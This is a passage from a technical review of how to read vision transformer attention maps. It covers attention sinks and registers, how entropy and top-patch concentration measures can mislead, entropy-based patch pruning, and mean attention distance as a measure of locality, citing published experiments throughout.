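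*Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) argues that the registers contain valuable information beyond what is in the CLS token, and uses it for other tasks. On ImageNet, however, when Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers in addition to the CLS token and the average patch, accuracy fell slightly in two DINOv2 models and rose by only 0.12 points in a third. Jiang and colleagues found that a single merged register reproduced the effect of four trained ones only approximately (a cosine similarity of 0.834, where 1 means the same direction), so trained registers may do something more. These results are compatible with the averaging experiment, which shows only that ImageNet classification doesn't depend on the extra information.

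### What the position of the peak tells us

The model performs much worse without the attention to a sink, but the position of the peak is poor evidence that the image content there matters. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, ten neurons determine where the peak appears, and the peak can be moved outside the image without lowering average accuracy. If the attention map of a bird photo has a bright square in the sky, that probably doesn't mean the model used the sky to recognise the bird.

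Besides changing the attention map, the edit gives the chosen token a different vector, so that token loses its own content. Jiang and colleagues used this in a test on about 1,000 photographs with a misleading word placed on an object. CLIP gave the answer suggested by the word in 50.5% of cases. After they moved the sinks onto the patches with the word, this fell to 7.5%, practically the same as when they painted over the word with its average colour (7.6%). Moving a sink onto a patch therefore works much like erasing the patch. The unchanged zero-shot accuracy was measured with a sink moved to an added token outside the image, so it gives no reason to think that a sink could sit on the main object without harm.

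Average accuracy can also stay the same when an edit corrects some predictions and makes others wrong. To see how the edit affects the classification of a particular image, one would have to compare the class scores before and after the edit.

Many attention peaks are not sinks. Su and colleagues argue that a token with high attention is a sink only if its contribution doesn't match that attention. In DINO, which has no high-norm patches, the regions that get the most attention usually lie on an object. A model with sinks can also attend strongly to informative patches. Sinks are a specific reason to distrust certain peaks, but the others still need testing.

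Removing the sinks does not make the remaining map faithful either. Jiang and colleagues tested only how plausible the maps are, by comparing them with the same object outlines that Gandelsman and colleagues had used. The test-time register raised OpenCLIP's overlap score from 34.7 to 40.0 but lowered the share of correctly assigned pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%. The DINOv2 model with trained registers had a lower overlap score than the ordinary one (33.9 against 38.3), although its maps look cleaner.

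### Masking sinks and separating the CLS token

Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, found two or three sinks per image in CLIP ViT-L/14. When they masked the strongest one as it formed, so that other tokens couldn't attend to it, another patch developed a large vector and became a sink in its place. Masking that patch produced another replacement, and the replacements appeared in a roughly fixed order. Blocking one high-attention patch may therefore leave the output unchanged simply because another patch has replaced it.

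Lu and colleagues consider sinks essential in the middle of the network but mildly harmful towards the end, where they interfere with the CLS token's collection of information. Masking them in the last layers made the features less noisy and modestly improved results on several tasks. This suggests that a last-layer attention map can peak at a token the model needed a few layers earlier but no longer needs.

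In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from processing the CLS token and the patch tokens with the same learned matrices, although they serve different purposes. They noticed that the normalisation step before attention already separates the two kinds of token. So they gave each kind its own normalisation and, in some layers, its own query, key and value matrices. The tokens still exchange information through attention.

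This added about 8% to the number of parameters and improved the labelling of image regions by up to 2.2 points of overlap, while classification accuracy stayed roughly the same. The models compared already had a constant for the heads to attend to, so the gain was in addition to any effect of that remedy for sinks. The gain concerns the quality of patch tokens. No one has yet tested whether attention maps from these models agree better with effects on the output.

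### Telling a sink from evidence

Anyone who finds a bright patch on an attention map can start by measuring its norm. A sink's norm is usually far outside the range of the other patches' norms, but no single cutoff works for every model. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead counted the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. Because that rule labels some tokens as outliers even in a model without sinks, it is better to plot all the norms and look for a separate group.

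The layer at which norms are measured also matters. In DINOv2's Large model, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw a strong attention peak at a patch whose final norm was ordinary, and concluded that it was not a high-norm token. But Jiang and colleagues report that in DINOv2 ViT-L/14 the extreme norms arise at layer 17 and drop again in the last layer, so they used the second-to-last layer to find the sinks. Checking only the final vectors could miss them.

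Thresholds on attention need similar care. Su and colleagues describe a rule from work on language models that calls a token a sink if the total attention it receives from all tokens exceeds some multiple of the average, for example 1,000 times. In ViT-Base/16, each of the 197 tokens gives out attention that sums to 1, so a token receives a total of 1 on average and 197 at most. A threshold of 1,000 times the average could therefore never identify a sink in this model. Lu and colleagues use a rule better suited to images. They call a patch a sink if the CLS token attends to the patch more than to itself, averaged over the heads of a suitable middle or late layer. This rule still misses some sinks on the first pass, so they mask the ones they find and repeat.

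Another check is to run the model on unrelated images. Sinks move with the plain areas of a picture, so the brightest square may move too, although it will often be near the border. The token's vector should recur, with the same few enormous numbers in the same positions. If the peak appears in the same corner of every image, even when that corner is empty, the corner's content can't be the reason. This would be worth checking for a head like the one that attends to stamped text in the corner of chest X-rays.

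The most direct way to check whether a bright patch is a sink is to replace it with a similar piece of background, run the model again, and compare the new attention map and class scores with the originals. If the peak stays where it is or moves to another plain patch, and the scores barely change, the patch was probably a sink. If the scores change substantially, the patch's content mattered, regardless of its norm. Painting over the misleading words in the CLIP photographs changed the scores substantially.

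A small change in the scores is harder to interpret, because neighbouring patches may supply the same evidence. If the patch has an ordinary norm, a small change suggests that its evidence is redundant, and changing the neighbouring patches as well would test this.

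## Attention entropy and top-patch concentration

ViT-Base/16 produces 144 CLS attention maps per image, or 144,000 for a test on 1,000 images. That is too many to inspect by eye, so researchers usually reduce each map to a number. Attention entropy measures how spread out the weights are, and top-patch concentration measures how much weight falls on the most attended patches. Low entropy or high concentration does not show that a head is attending to an object, because an attention sink on a patch of empty sky gives the same readings.

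### The two measures

Take the CLS token's weights on the 196 patches in one head and divide each by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the results p₁ to p₁₉₆. The Shannon entropy of the map is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where a patch with no weight adds nothing to the sum. H is 0 if one patch has all the weight. It reaches its maximum, ln 196 = 5.28, if every patch has the same weight. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the same maximum is 7.61.

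Dividing H by ln 196 gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. The effective number of patches, exp(H), is the number of patches that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight equally.

The concentration measures are simpler, since the top-1 weight is the largest p and the top-k share is the sum of the k largest. The table gives all these measures for four invented heads. The spiked head puts half its weight on one patch and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 195. The even head gives equal weight to 28 patches and none to the rest. The sink-dominated head puts 0.9 on one patch and spreads 0.1 over the others.

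| Head | Entropy (nats) | Normalised | Effective patches | Top-1 weight | Top-10 share | Top-20 share | Entropy without the top patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.28 | 1.00 | 196 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.27 |
| Spiked | 3.33 | 0.63 | 28 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 5.27 |
| Even | 3.33 | 0.63 | 28 | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 3.30 |
| Sink-dominated | 0.85 | 0.16 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 5.27 |

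The spiked and even heads have the same entropy, 3.33, but their top-1 weights differ by a factor of 14. The spiked head's weight of 0.5 and the even head's weight of 0.036 are the highest and lowest possible with 196 patches at that entropy. Which head is more concentrated by top-k share depends on k, since the spiked head has the larger top-10 share but the smaller top-20 share.

The last column comes from removing the most attended patch and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. The even head hardly changes, but the spiked head becomes uniform, so apart from one patch it had no preference at all. Splitting the entropy into two parts shows why. If the top patch has weight m, and H_rest is the entropy of the other patches after rescaling, then

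H = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) + (1 − m) H_rest

For the spiked head this is 0.69 + 0.5 × 5.27 = 3.33. The factor (1 − m) means that the more weight one patch takes, the less the distribution over the other patches affects the entropy. Suppose a sink takes 0.9 of the weight and the remaining 0.1 falls evenly on ten patches that show a bird. The entropy is 0.56. If that 0.1 were spread evenly over all the other patches instead, the entropy would be 0.85. Both values suggest a very focused head, and the difference between them is small. Without the sink, the two entropies would be 2.30 and 5.27.

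It therefore makes sense to report entropy with and without the top patch. Removing one patch isn't always enough, because an image can have several sinks. If the top patch shows the object, removing it discards the information the map was meant to provide.

Entropy can also hide a spike that the top-1 weight shows directly. If the chest X-ray head that put 0.346 of its attention on one corner patch spread the rest evenly, its normalised entropy would be 0.78, which most readers would take to mean diffuse attention.

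### Choices that change the number

Two papers can both report "attention entropy" for the same model and mean different quantities.

The formula above uses the CLS token's row of the weight table, but entropy can also be computed from the patches' rows. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) leave out the CLS token. They rescale each patch's weights on itself and the other patches to sum to 1, compute the entropy of each row, and average over the rows. This suits their question of how patches exchange information, but it gives little information about the last layer of a model that classifies from the CLS vector, because only the CLS row affects the prediction there.

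The entropy of the CLS token's attention can rank models in the opposite order from the entropy of the patch tokens' attention. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, compared ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet without labels. Averaged over all layers, the entropy of the CLS token's attention to patches was 5.03 nats in MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and 4.70 in DINO. These values correspond to about 153 and 110 effective patches, so MAE's CLS token is less selective. But MAE's patch tokens have lower attention entropy than DINO's.

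The entropy can be computed with or without the CLS token's weight on itself. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues remove this weight first, as the formula above does. In all three MAE model sizes they studied, the CLS token puts around 40–50% of its attention on itself. Suppose it puts 0.45 on itself and spreads the rest evenly over the patches. With the self-weight removed, the entropy is at its maximum of 5.28. With it included, the entropy is 3.59, or about 36 effective tokens, so a head that treats all patches equally looks fairly selective. It is best to report the self-weight next to the entropy, since the two can change independently. When Przewięźlikowski and colleagues trained MAE further to classify ImageNet, its CLS token became more selective among patches and also put even more weight on itself. The weight on any registers is also best reported separately.

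It matters just as much whether the heads are averaged before or after computing the entropy. If two heads each put all their weight on a single patch, but on different patches, each has an entropy of 0, and so the average is 0. Averaging their maps first gives a map with 0.5 on each patch, whose entropy is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The entropy of an averaged map is never lower than the average of the heads' entropies, and the gap measures how much the heads' maps differ. With 12 heads, the gap can reach ln 12 = 2.48 nats. Averaging the maps of many images before computing the entropy has the same effect.

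In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) tried to make the heads of a DINOv2 model with registers specialise in different parts of the image. During training they picked a random box in each image, kept only the five of 16 heads that attended most to the box, and trained the model's output to match what a second copy of the model produced from the box alone. A second loss term did the same for everything outside the box.

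| Training | Average of the heads' entropies | Entropy of the averaged map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DINOv2 | 0.884 | 0.927 |
| With the two added terms | 0.749 | 0.917 |

The values are normalised and come from the ImageNet validation images. Out of 196 patches, the effective number fell from about 106 to about 52 for the typical head, but only from 133 to 126 for the averaged map. Someone who measured only the averaged map would have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

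Dallain and colleagues take the maximum over heads. The resulting map doesn't sum to 1, so it needs rescaling before its entropy is meaningful.

Normalised entropy still depends on the number of patches. A head that attends evenly to a quarter of the image has a normalised entropy of 0.74 on a grid of 196 patches and 0.79 on a grid of 784. Dividing the effective number of patches by the total gives 0.25 in both cases, so this ratio is better for comparing models with different grids.

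### Similar entropy in different places

Swapping the weights of any two patches leaves the entropy unchanged. A map with 28 equal weights on a dog and a map with 28 equal weights on the wall behind it therefore have the same entropy, and so does a map with the 28 patches scattered all over the picture. The same is true of the top-1 weight and the top-k share. (Attention distance, which does use positions, can separate the scattered case from the other two.)

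Przewięźlikowski and colleagues showed how much this matters for classification by averaging the final patch tokens of an MAE model with different sets of weights and training a linear classifier on each average. One set of weights came from a small linear model trained jointly with the classifier to score patches.

| Weights used to average the patch tokens | Entropy (nats) | ImageNet accuracy |
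|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.28 | 65.8% |
| MAE's CLS attention, averaged over heads | 5.14 | 67.8% |
| DINO's CLS attention, averaged over heads | 4.89 | 70.9% |
| Learned scores | 4.80 | 71.6% |
| MAE's CLS attention, lowest-entropy head | 4.77 | 66.3% |
| MAE's attention from the central patch | 4.70 | 65.2% |

The last three rows have nearly the same entropy, but their accuracies range from 65.2% to 71.6%. Using only MAE's most concentrated head was worse than averaging all its heads and barely better than equal weights. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues explain that different heads attend to different parts of an image, so the most concentrated one may well miss the object. Selecting low-entropy heads for a heatmap carries the same risk.

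This test measured how useful the weights are for building a new classifier, so it doesn't show which patches an existing classifier depends on.

### Whether a focused map means an easier image

Dallain and colleagues expected entropy to predict how much of an image a model needs to classify it. They reasoned that if attention is concentrated on one small area, a few glances at that area should be enough.

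They ran a DINO model on each full image from the ImageNet validation set and took its last-layer attention map. They found the map's peak, cut out the square of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 patches around it, and ran the model on those patches alone, with a ready-made linear classifier on top. Then they blocked that area of the map, found the new peak, added its square to the input and classified again, repeating this for up to ten squares. As a control, they did the same with randomly placed squares.

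Accuracy rose much faster when squares were revealed in order of attention than in random order, especially over the first few squares. Because the attention-guided squares overlapped more, they usually revealed fewer distinct patches, so the advantage didn't come from seeing more of the image. Dallain and colleagues recovered most of the full-image accuracy with less than half of the pixels, but recovered all of it only when nearly the whole image was visible.

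Random squares are a weak control because photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so Dallain and colleagues also tried stronger ones. On a smaller set of larger images, DINO's maps gave about 5% higher accuracy throughout than the maps of two models that predict where people look. The researchers also gave a convolutional network, ResNet-50, a single 48 × 48 pixel crop from each image. It did best with the crop at DINO's attention peak, which beat a crop from the centre.

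This is good evidence that DINO's attention falls on regions that are informative for other networks as well as for DINO. It is weaker evidence about what DINO relies on when given the full image, because a region can be enough to classify the image by itself and still be redundant when the rest of the image is present.

Contrary to their initial intuition, Dallain and colleagues found that entropy did not reliably predict how many attention-guided squares the model needed before its first correct answer. Images with higher-entropy maps generally needed slightly more squares, but some low-entropy images needed many, even when the first square contained the whole object, and some high-entropy images needed very few. They suggest that the model sometimes needs the object's surroundings, or that cropping disturbs it.

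The number of squares is itself a rather noisy measure. The model often changed its answer as more squares appeared, going from right to wrong and sometimes back again. The score exceeded full-image accuracy when an image counted as correct if any of its ten attempts was correct, but this scoring gave the model ten chances per image. Some of the scatter in the entropy results probably comes from the model first reaching the correct answer by luck.

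With random squares the relation was reversed, and low-entropy images took longer, probably because small objects produce concentrated maps and are easy for random squares to miss. If so, entropy partly measures how much of the picture the object fills, which is more a property of the photograph than of the model's decision.

Dallain and colleagues report entropies around 6.0 without giving a unit, which makes the values hard to compare with other work. An entropy of 6.0 nats is impossible over 196 patches. They may have used bits, in which case 6.0 corresponds to 64 effective patches, or they may not have rescaled the merged map.

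### Entropy as a reason to discard a patch

A vision transformer runs faster if it drops some patches partway through. The usual method, EViT, keeps the patches that receive the most attention from the CLS token. Aizawa and Igaue (2026), in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning*, instead score each patch by the entropy of its own row of attention weights. They noticed that in DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, object patches tend to attend selectively and background patches broadly, so they keep the low-entropy patches.

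They also use Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

H_α = ln(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. As α grows, the largest weights count for more, and in the limit only the top-1 weight matters (H_∞ = −ln p_max). Rényi entropy therefore connects the two kinds of measure in this section. The even head from the first table has 28 effective patches at every α. The spiked head has 28 at α = 1, but 4.0 at α = 2 and 2.2 at α = 10.

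Aizawa and Igaue pruned patches at three layers of DeiT-S while fine-tuning it on each of three datasets. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, keeping 70% of the patches at each pruning step with α = 10 gave 86.72% accuracy. The unpruned model scored 86.74%, and EViT scored 86.46%.

That comparison favors Aizawa and Igaue's method, because they picked the best order separately for each share of patches kept. With plain Shannon entropy throughout, their method beat EViT at four of seven settings on ImageNet-100 (by 0.34 points at most), at three of seven on photographs of aircraft, and at none on photographs of flowers. The aircraft results also vary erratically. EViT scored 71.3% when it kept 90% of the patches per step and 78.8% when it kept 50%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance variation in training. The model also trains further with the patches missing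 and can learn to do without them, so high accuracy after pruning doesn't show that the original model didn't use those patches.

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Rényi Entropy*, avoid this last problem by pruning without further training. They score each patch by the attention it receives from all tokens, which is its column in the weight table. The score, derived from the Rényi formula, is the nth root of the sum of these weights, each raised to the power n. They keep the patches that score highest. In one test they removed 144 of ViT-B/16's 196 patches over the first six layers. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.3% with their score and to 72.0% with CLS attention.

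Su, Zhang and Zhang describe a high score as a consensus among tokens that a patch is important. However, a column, unlike a row, needn't sum to 1, so the score depends on both how much attention a patch receives and how concentrated that attention is. With n = 2, a patch that receives 0.5 from each of 197 tokens scores 7.0, and a patch that receives 0.9 from a single token and nothing from the others scores 0.9. A sink would therefore rank very high. Keeping it may be sensible, since models can depend on sinks, but its high score doesn't mean that the patch shows anything important.

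Their baseline result is more informative about heatmaps. They pruned a small vision transformer at three layers, starting with the first, and kept 70% of the patches each time. Accuracy was 66.1% when they chose patches by CLS attention and 73.2% when they chose at random. Dallain and colleagues likewise found that first-layer attention guided their squares worse than chance. This fits how the model works, because the CLS token's query in the first layer is the same for every image. The problem may persist into the middle layers. In CLIP ViT-L/14, Lu and colleagues found that the CLS token's vector was less useful there for classifying the image than ordinary patch tokens, and became more useful only in the last layers. A low CLS entropy in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the head's attention is on the object.

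### Entropy during training

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) observed that attention entropy often drops very low when training becomes unstable. They saw this entropy collapse first in vision transformers on ImageNet, then in models for speech, translation and text. Their remedy, σReparam, changes how the network scales its weight matrices. It let them train without several of the usual stabilising measures, such as raising the learning rate slowly at the start.

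They call the collapse a common symptom of instability, which leaves open whether it causes the instability. Either way, very low entropy can be a warning sign during training, even when someone presents it as focus.

Among models that train normally, entropy and accuracy do not always change together. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small vision transformer, with about 2.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They tried two ways of varying the training images: CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels accordingly, and AutoAugment, which changes shapes and colours.

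| Training | Accuracy | Lowest normalised entropy of any head |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.5% | 0.551 |
| Basic with CutMix | 55.1% | 0.096 |
| Basic with AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.763 |

Adding either CutMix or AutoAugment raised accuracy by almost 7 points, but CutMix produced at least one extremely concentrated head, while AutoAugment left even the most concentrated head more diffuse than before. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained each version only once, so the exact values could shift, though a gap this large is unlikely to vanish. They measured patch rows, and CLS rows might behave differently. But Nozawa and colleagues also found that lower entropy didn't come with higher accuracy for the CLS token. The entropy of their specialised heads fell a good deal, and the accuracy of a linear classifier on the model's features fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.8%.

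### Entropy and correct predictions

A user would most like to know whether a diffuse map indicates a wrong or uncertain prediction. Few studies seem to have tested this for the CLS token of an image classifier, and the experiment by Dallain and colleagues is the closest. They measured certainty using the entropy of the 1,000 class probabilities, which is different from attention entropy. Images that needed few squares tended to be the ones the model classified with most certainty when given the whole image. But they compared the number of squares with certainty and with attention entropy, and didn't compare those two directly. Since the number of squares is only weakly related to attention entropy, the results don't show that attention entropy predicts certainty.

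*From Saliency to Discriminability* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for models that rank images by how well they match a text. It averages the attention from the text to the image in each layer and computes the normalised entropy of that average. Layers with lower entropy had more reliable attention scores, with a correlation of 0.87. However, this result compares layers within a model, and the entropy profile across layers was almost identical on two collections of photographs (a correlation of 0.9993). Entropy may therefore help to choose a layer without helping to distinguish trustworthy predictions from doubtful ones.

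Settling this question for classifiers would require comparing attention entropy between correct and incorrect predictions within the same head and layer, with attention sinks removed and objects of similar size. Entropy would also have to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions better than the predicted class's probability, which the model already outputs.

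## How far heads look: attention distance and locality

Mean attention distance is the attention-weighted average distance in the image between a patch and the patches it attends to. Unlike entropy, it depends on where the patches are. Researchers call a head local if this distance is short and global if it is long.

### The measure and its baseline

In one head, let aᵢⱼ be the weight that patch i gives patch j, and let d(i, j) be the straight-line distance between them, counted in patches. For a grid of N patches, the mean attention distance is

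D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ d(i, j)

Dividing D by the grid's diagonal, the distance between opposite corner patches, gives a value between 0 and 1. The diagonal of a 14 × 14 grid is 13√2, or about 18.4 patches.

A head with no spatial preference has a D between 0 and 1, so D is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose every patch in a 3 × 3 grid attends evenly to all nine. The central patch has itself at distance 0, four patches at distance 1 and four at √2, so its mean distance is 1.07. For a corner patch, the mean is 1.63, and the difference comes only from its position. On the 14 × 14 grid of ViT-Base/16, even attention gives a mean distance of about 5.4 patches from the centre, 10.1 from a corner and 7.28 averaged over all patches, or 0.40 of the diagonal. A head with no spatial preference therefore has a D of about 0.40, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign of fairly local attention.

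The baseline also depends on how distance is measured. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measure it in pixels, so a head that attends evenly to the whole image would score about 116. *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2021) adds the horizontal and vertical distances, each as a fraction of the grid's size, so the same head would score 0.66.

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, use the formula above, in patches, and call the result nonlocality. They describe it as the number of patches between the query patch and the centre of attention, which isn't quite right. In the 3 × 3 example, the central patch's attention is centred on itself, yet its distance is 1.07. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) separates the two ideas, using "distance" for the size of the attended area and "offset" for its shift away from the query. It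 describes early heads that attend far from the query although their distance is small. By the formula above this can't happen, because the average distance is never less than the distance to the average position. The paper apparently uses the same name for a different quantity.

The CLS token has no position in the grid, so the formula doesn't cover its attention, which is what heatmaps usually show. Placing the token at the centre of the image would make a head count as local whenever the object was in the middle.

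Patches also put weight on the CLS token. Santiago Toledo and Martínez drop that weight and rescale the rest, as they do for entropy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't mention it. If every patch put half its weight on the CLS token and spread the rest evenly over a 14 × 14 grid, the mean attention distance would be 7.28 patches with rescaling, or 3.64 if the CLS token counted as being at distance zero.

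### Local and global heads at different depths

Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged each head's attention distance over 128 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image and others only to the area at or near the query patch. The distance increased with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely. Very local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, which run a convolutional network on the image first, so the local heads may do a similar job to early convolutions.

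Whether a model learns local heads seems to depend on how much data it is trained on. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million images, with models trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million. When trained on JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 had both local and global heads in their two lowest layers and only global heads in their two highest. When trained only on ImageNet, both models failed to learn local attention in their lowest layers and were much less accurate. Raghu and colleagues suggest that using local information in the early layers is important for good performance.

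The smaller ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, learned local heads from ImageNet alone. Raghu and colleagues add that it performed similarly with either training set, which would fit their explanation. The accuracies that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had published fit it less well:

| Model | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 73.4% | 80.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 87.1% |

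If these figures apply to the models that Raghu and colleagues measured, ViT-B/32 gained 7 points of accuracy from the extra data, although it had local heads with or without that data. ViT-L/16 was also more accurate than ViT-B/32 when both were trained on ImageNet, even though only ViT-B/32 had local heads.

*ViT-P* (2022) also found fewer local heads and lower accuracy in a ViT-B model trained on less data. But in its experiments, the first two layers lacked local heads even after training on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with the ViT-B/32 result unless patch size or training details also matter.

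Lower layers can probably learn to attend locally from ImageNet alone if the training recipe is carefully tuned, because d'Ascoli and colleagues found short attention distances in the lower layers of DeiT-S, which was trained this way. They tracked nonlocality, a measure of attention distance, over 300 epochs (passes through the training images). It fell in all 12 layers during the first few epochs, then stayed low in the lower layers and gradually rose again in the upper ones.

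Heo and colleagues saw the same profile in a trained model of this size, with both entropy and distance increasing with depth. They also built PiT, a vision transformer that shrinks its patch grid with depth, in two steps, as convolutional networks do. PiT's attention distances were longer than the ordinary model's in the first two layers and shorter in layers 9 to 11. Trained with the same recipe, PiT was also more accurate on ImageNet (80.9% against 79.8%). Models with more local early layers therefore aren't always more accurate, although PiT differs in other ways, such as starting from a finer grid.

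Attention distance also doesn't rise steadily with depth in every model. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared ViT-B/16 models trained in six different ways. In all six, the average distance started fairly high and dipped around layers 3 to 6. It then rose in the models trained with labels or captions and in DINO and MoCo-v3, which learn by comparing altered copies of images. It stayed lower in MAE and the similarly trained BEiT, which kept a mix of local and global heads through the last layer.

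### CutMix and a very local head

Santiago Toledo and Martínez tested whether the training procedure can produce local heads without a huge dataset. Their small model has eight layers of eight heads and an 8 × 8 patch grid. They trained it on CIFAR-100 with every combination of CutMix, AutoAugment and label smoothing (which makes the training labels slightly less certain). They then measured each head's attention distance on 5,000 test images, as a fraction of the diagonal.

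| Added to basic training | Accuracy | Shortest distance of any head | Longest distance of any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 0.316 | 0.588 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.315 | 0.463 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254 | 0.436 |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.6% | 0.210 | 0.449 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021 | 0.427 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 55.1% | 0.024 | 0.492 |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 60.3% | 0.009 | 0.481 |
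| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 | 0.482 |

Attention spread evenly over this grid gives a distance of about 0.418. The shortest distance was at most 0.024 in every model trained with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every model trained without it. The models didn't split the same way by accuracy. When added to label smoothing, CutMix and AutoAugment gave nearly the same accuracy, but the shortest distances differed by a factor of almost nine.

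Santiago Toledo and Martínez explain that CutMix hides part of each image, which pushes the early layers to find useful features in small neighbourhoods. This is plausible, but the most local head is odd evidence for it, because that head gathers almost nothing from its neighbourhood. Its attention distance of 0.008 is only 0.08 patches, and the nearest neighbour is one patch away, so at most about 8% of its attention between patches can go to other patches. The rest stays on the query patch itself. The other heads in its layer also had shorter distances than before, and they would be better evidence.

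The clean division may be specific to CIFAR-100. Santiago Toledo and Martínez also compared basic training with a full recipe on two other datasets. The full recipe lowered the shortest distance from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, where it used simpler colour changes instead of AutoAugment. Both full recipes included CutMix, but neither distance came close to the 0.008 measured on CIFAR-100. The Tiny-ImageNet distance was even higher than the 0.210 that the CIFAR-100 model reached without CutMix.

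They also conclude that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality. In the table, though, the shortest distance falls from 0.316 to 0.254 with AutoAugment, and to 0.210 with both AutoAugment and label smoothing. One training run per condition is too few to tell a small effect from chance. The shortest distance also describes only one of the 64 heads.

It is unclear how much of this applies to ViT-Base, which has about 36 times as many parameters. CutMix's effect on accuracy varies with model size. When Heo and colleagues added it to basic training on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 76.5% in a model with 22 million parameters but fell from 68.7% to 68.5% in one with 5.7 million. They didn't report its effect on attention distance.

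### Reading distance and entropy together

Entropy separates a head that attends to one neighbour from a head that attends to several, which distance alone can't do. Distance separates a head focused on a nearby patch from one focused on a distant patch. Santiago Toledo and Martínez therefore plot each head by both measures. The table gives values for invented heads on a 14 × 14 grid. The second and third rows ignore border effects.

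| Where every patch attends | Distance (patches) | Share of diagonal | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its right-hand neighbour | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The 3 × 3 block around it, evenly | 1.07 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| One patch at the centre of the image | 5.4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| One patch in a corner of the image | 10.1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| All patches, evenly | 7.28 | 0.40 | 1 |

The two measures sort heads into four kinds:

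- A short distance with low entropy means that patches attend to themselves or to one neighbour.
- A short distance with higher entropy means that they blend a neighbourhood.
- A long distance with low entropy means that they pick out one or a few distant patches.
- A long distance with high entropy means that they average over much of the image.

There is no sharp border between these kinds of head, and the patch grid rules out some combinations of distance and entropy. A head confined to a 3 × 3 block can't have a normalised entropy above 0.42, because it attends to at most nine patches. Distance and entropy would therefore tend to rise together even if training did nothing to link them. This explains part of the pattern that Santiago Toledo and Martínez found on CIFAR-100, where the fully augmented model's heads were local and concentrated in the first layer but global and diffuse in the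 deeper ones.

An attention sink can give a head a long attention distance and low entropy. If every patch attends to the same sink, the distance depends only on where the sink is. It is about 10.1 patches for a sink in the corner and 5.4 for one in the centre. If the sink falls in the plain background, moving that background would change the measured distance even if the head does the same thing.

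Attention distance and entropy don't measure the direction in which a head attends. A head that attends to the left-hand neighbour has the same distance and entropy as one that attends to the right-hand neighbour. Walmer and colleagues averaged each head's attention over 5,000 images after shifting every map so that the query patch was in the middle. They found heads that attend to their own patch or the surrounding area, heads that attend along a row or column, and heads that attend to a spot at a fixed offset, such as just above the query. The offset heads appeared in all six models, and Walmer and colleagues think vision transformers need them, because a head that blends its whole neighbourhood loses the information about which of two features is on the left.

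### What happens when attention is forced to be local

Testing whether a model needs local or long-range attention requires changing the attention and measuring accuracy. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) took trained models and, without retraining them, blocked attention between patches more than a set horizontal or vertical distance apart. Accuracy declined gradually as they shortened the permitted distance. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen pairs usually reduced accuracy much more, so these models depended more on attention between nearby patches than between randomly chosen ones.

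The exception was a large model trained only on ImageNet. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that large models trained this way don't learn local heads in their early layers, though neither group tested the connection.

The result doesn't show that the models can do without information from distant patches. Bhojanapalli and colleagues always allowed attention between the patches and the CLS token, so a distant patch could still pass information through that token. It could also pass information from neighbour to neighbour over several layers.

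d'Ascoli and colleagues built locality in from the start of training. In the first ten layers of ConViT, each head combines ordinary attention with attention that depends only on relative position. At the start, the positional part of each head points to a different nearby location, so that nine heads together imitate a 3 × 3 convolution. Training can then change this. In one comparison, d'Ascoli and colleagues froze these ten attention layers, so that only the MLPs there could learn.

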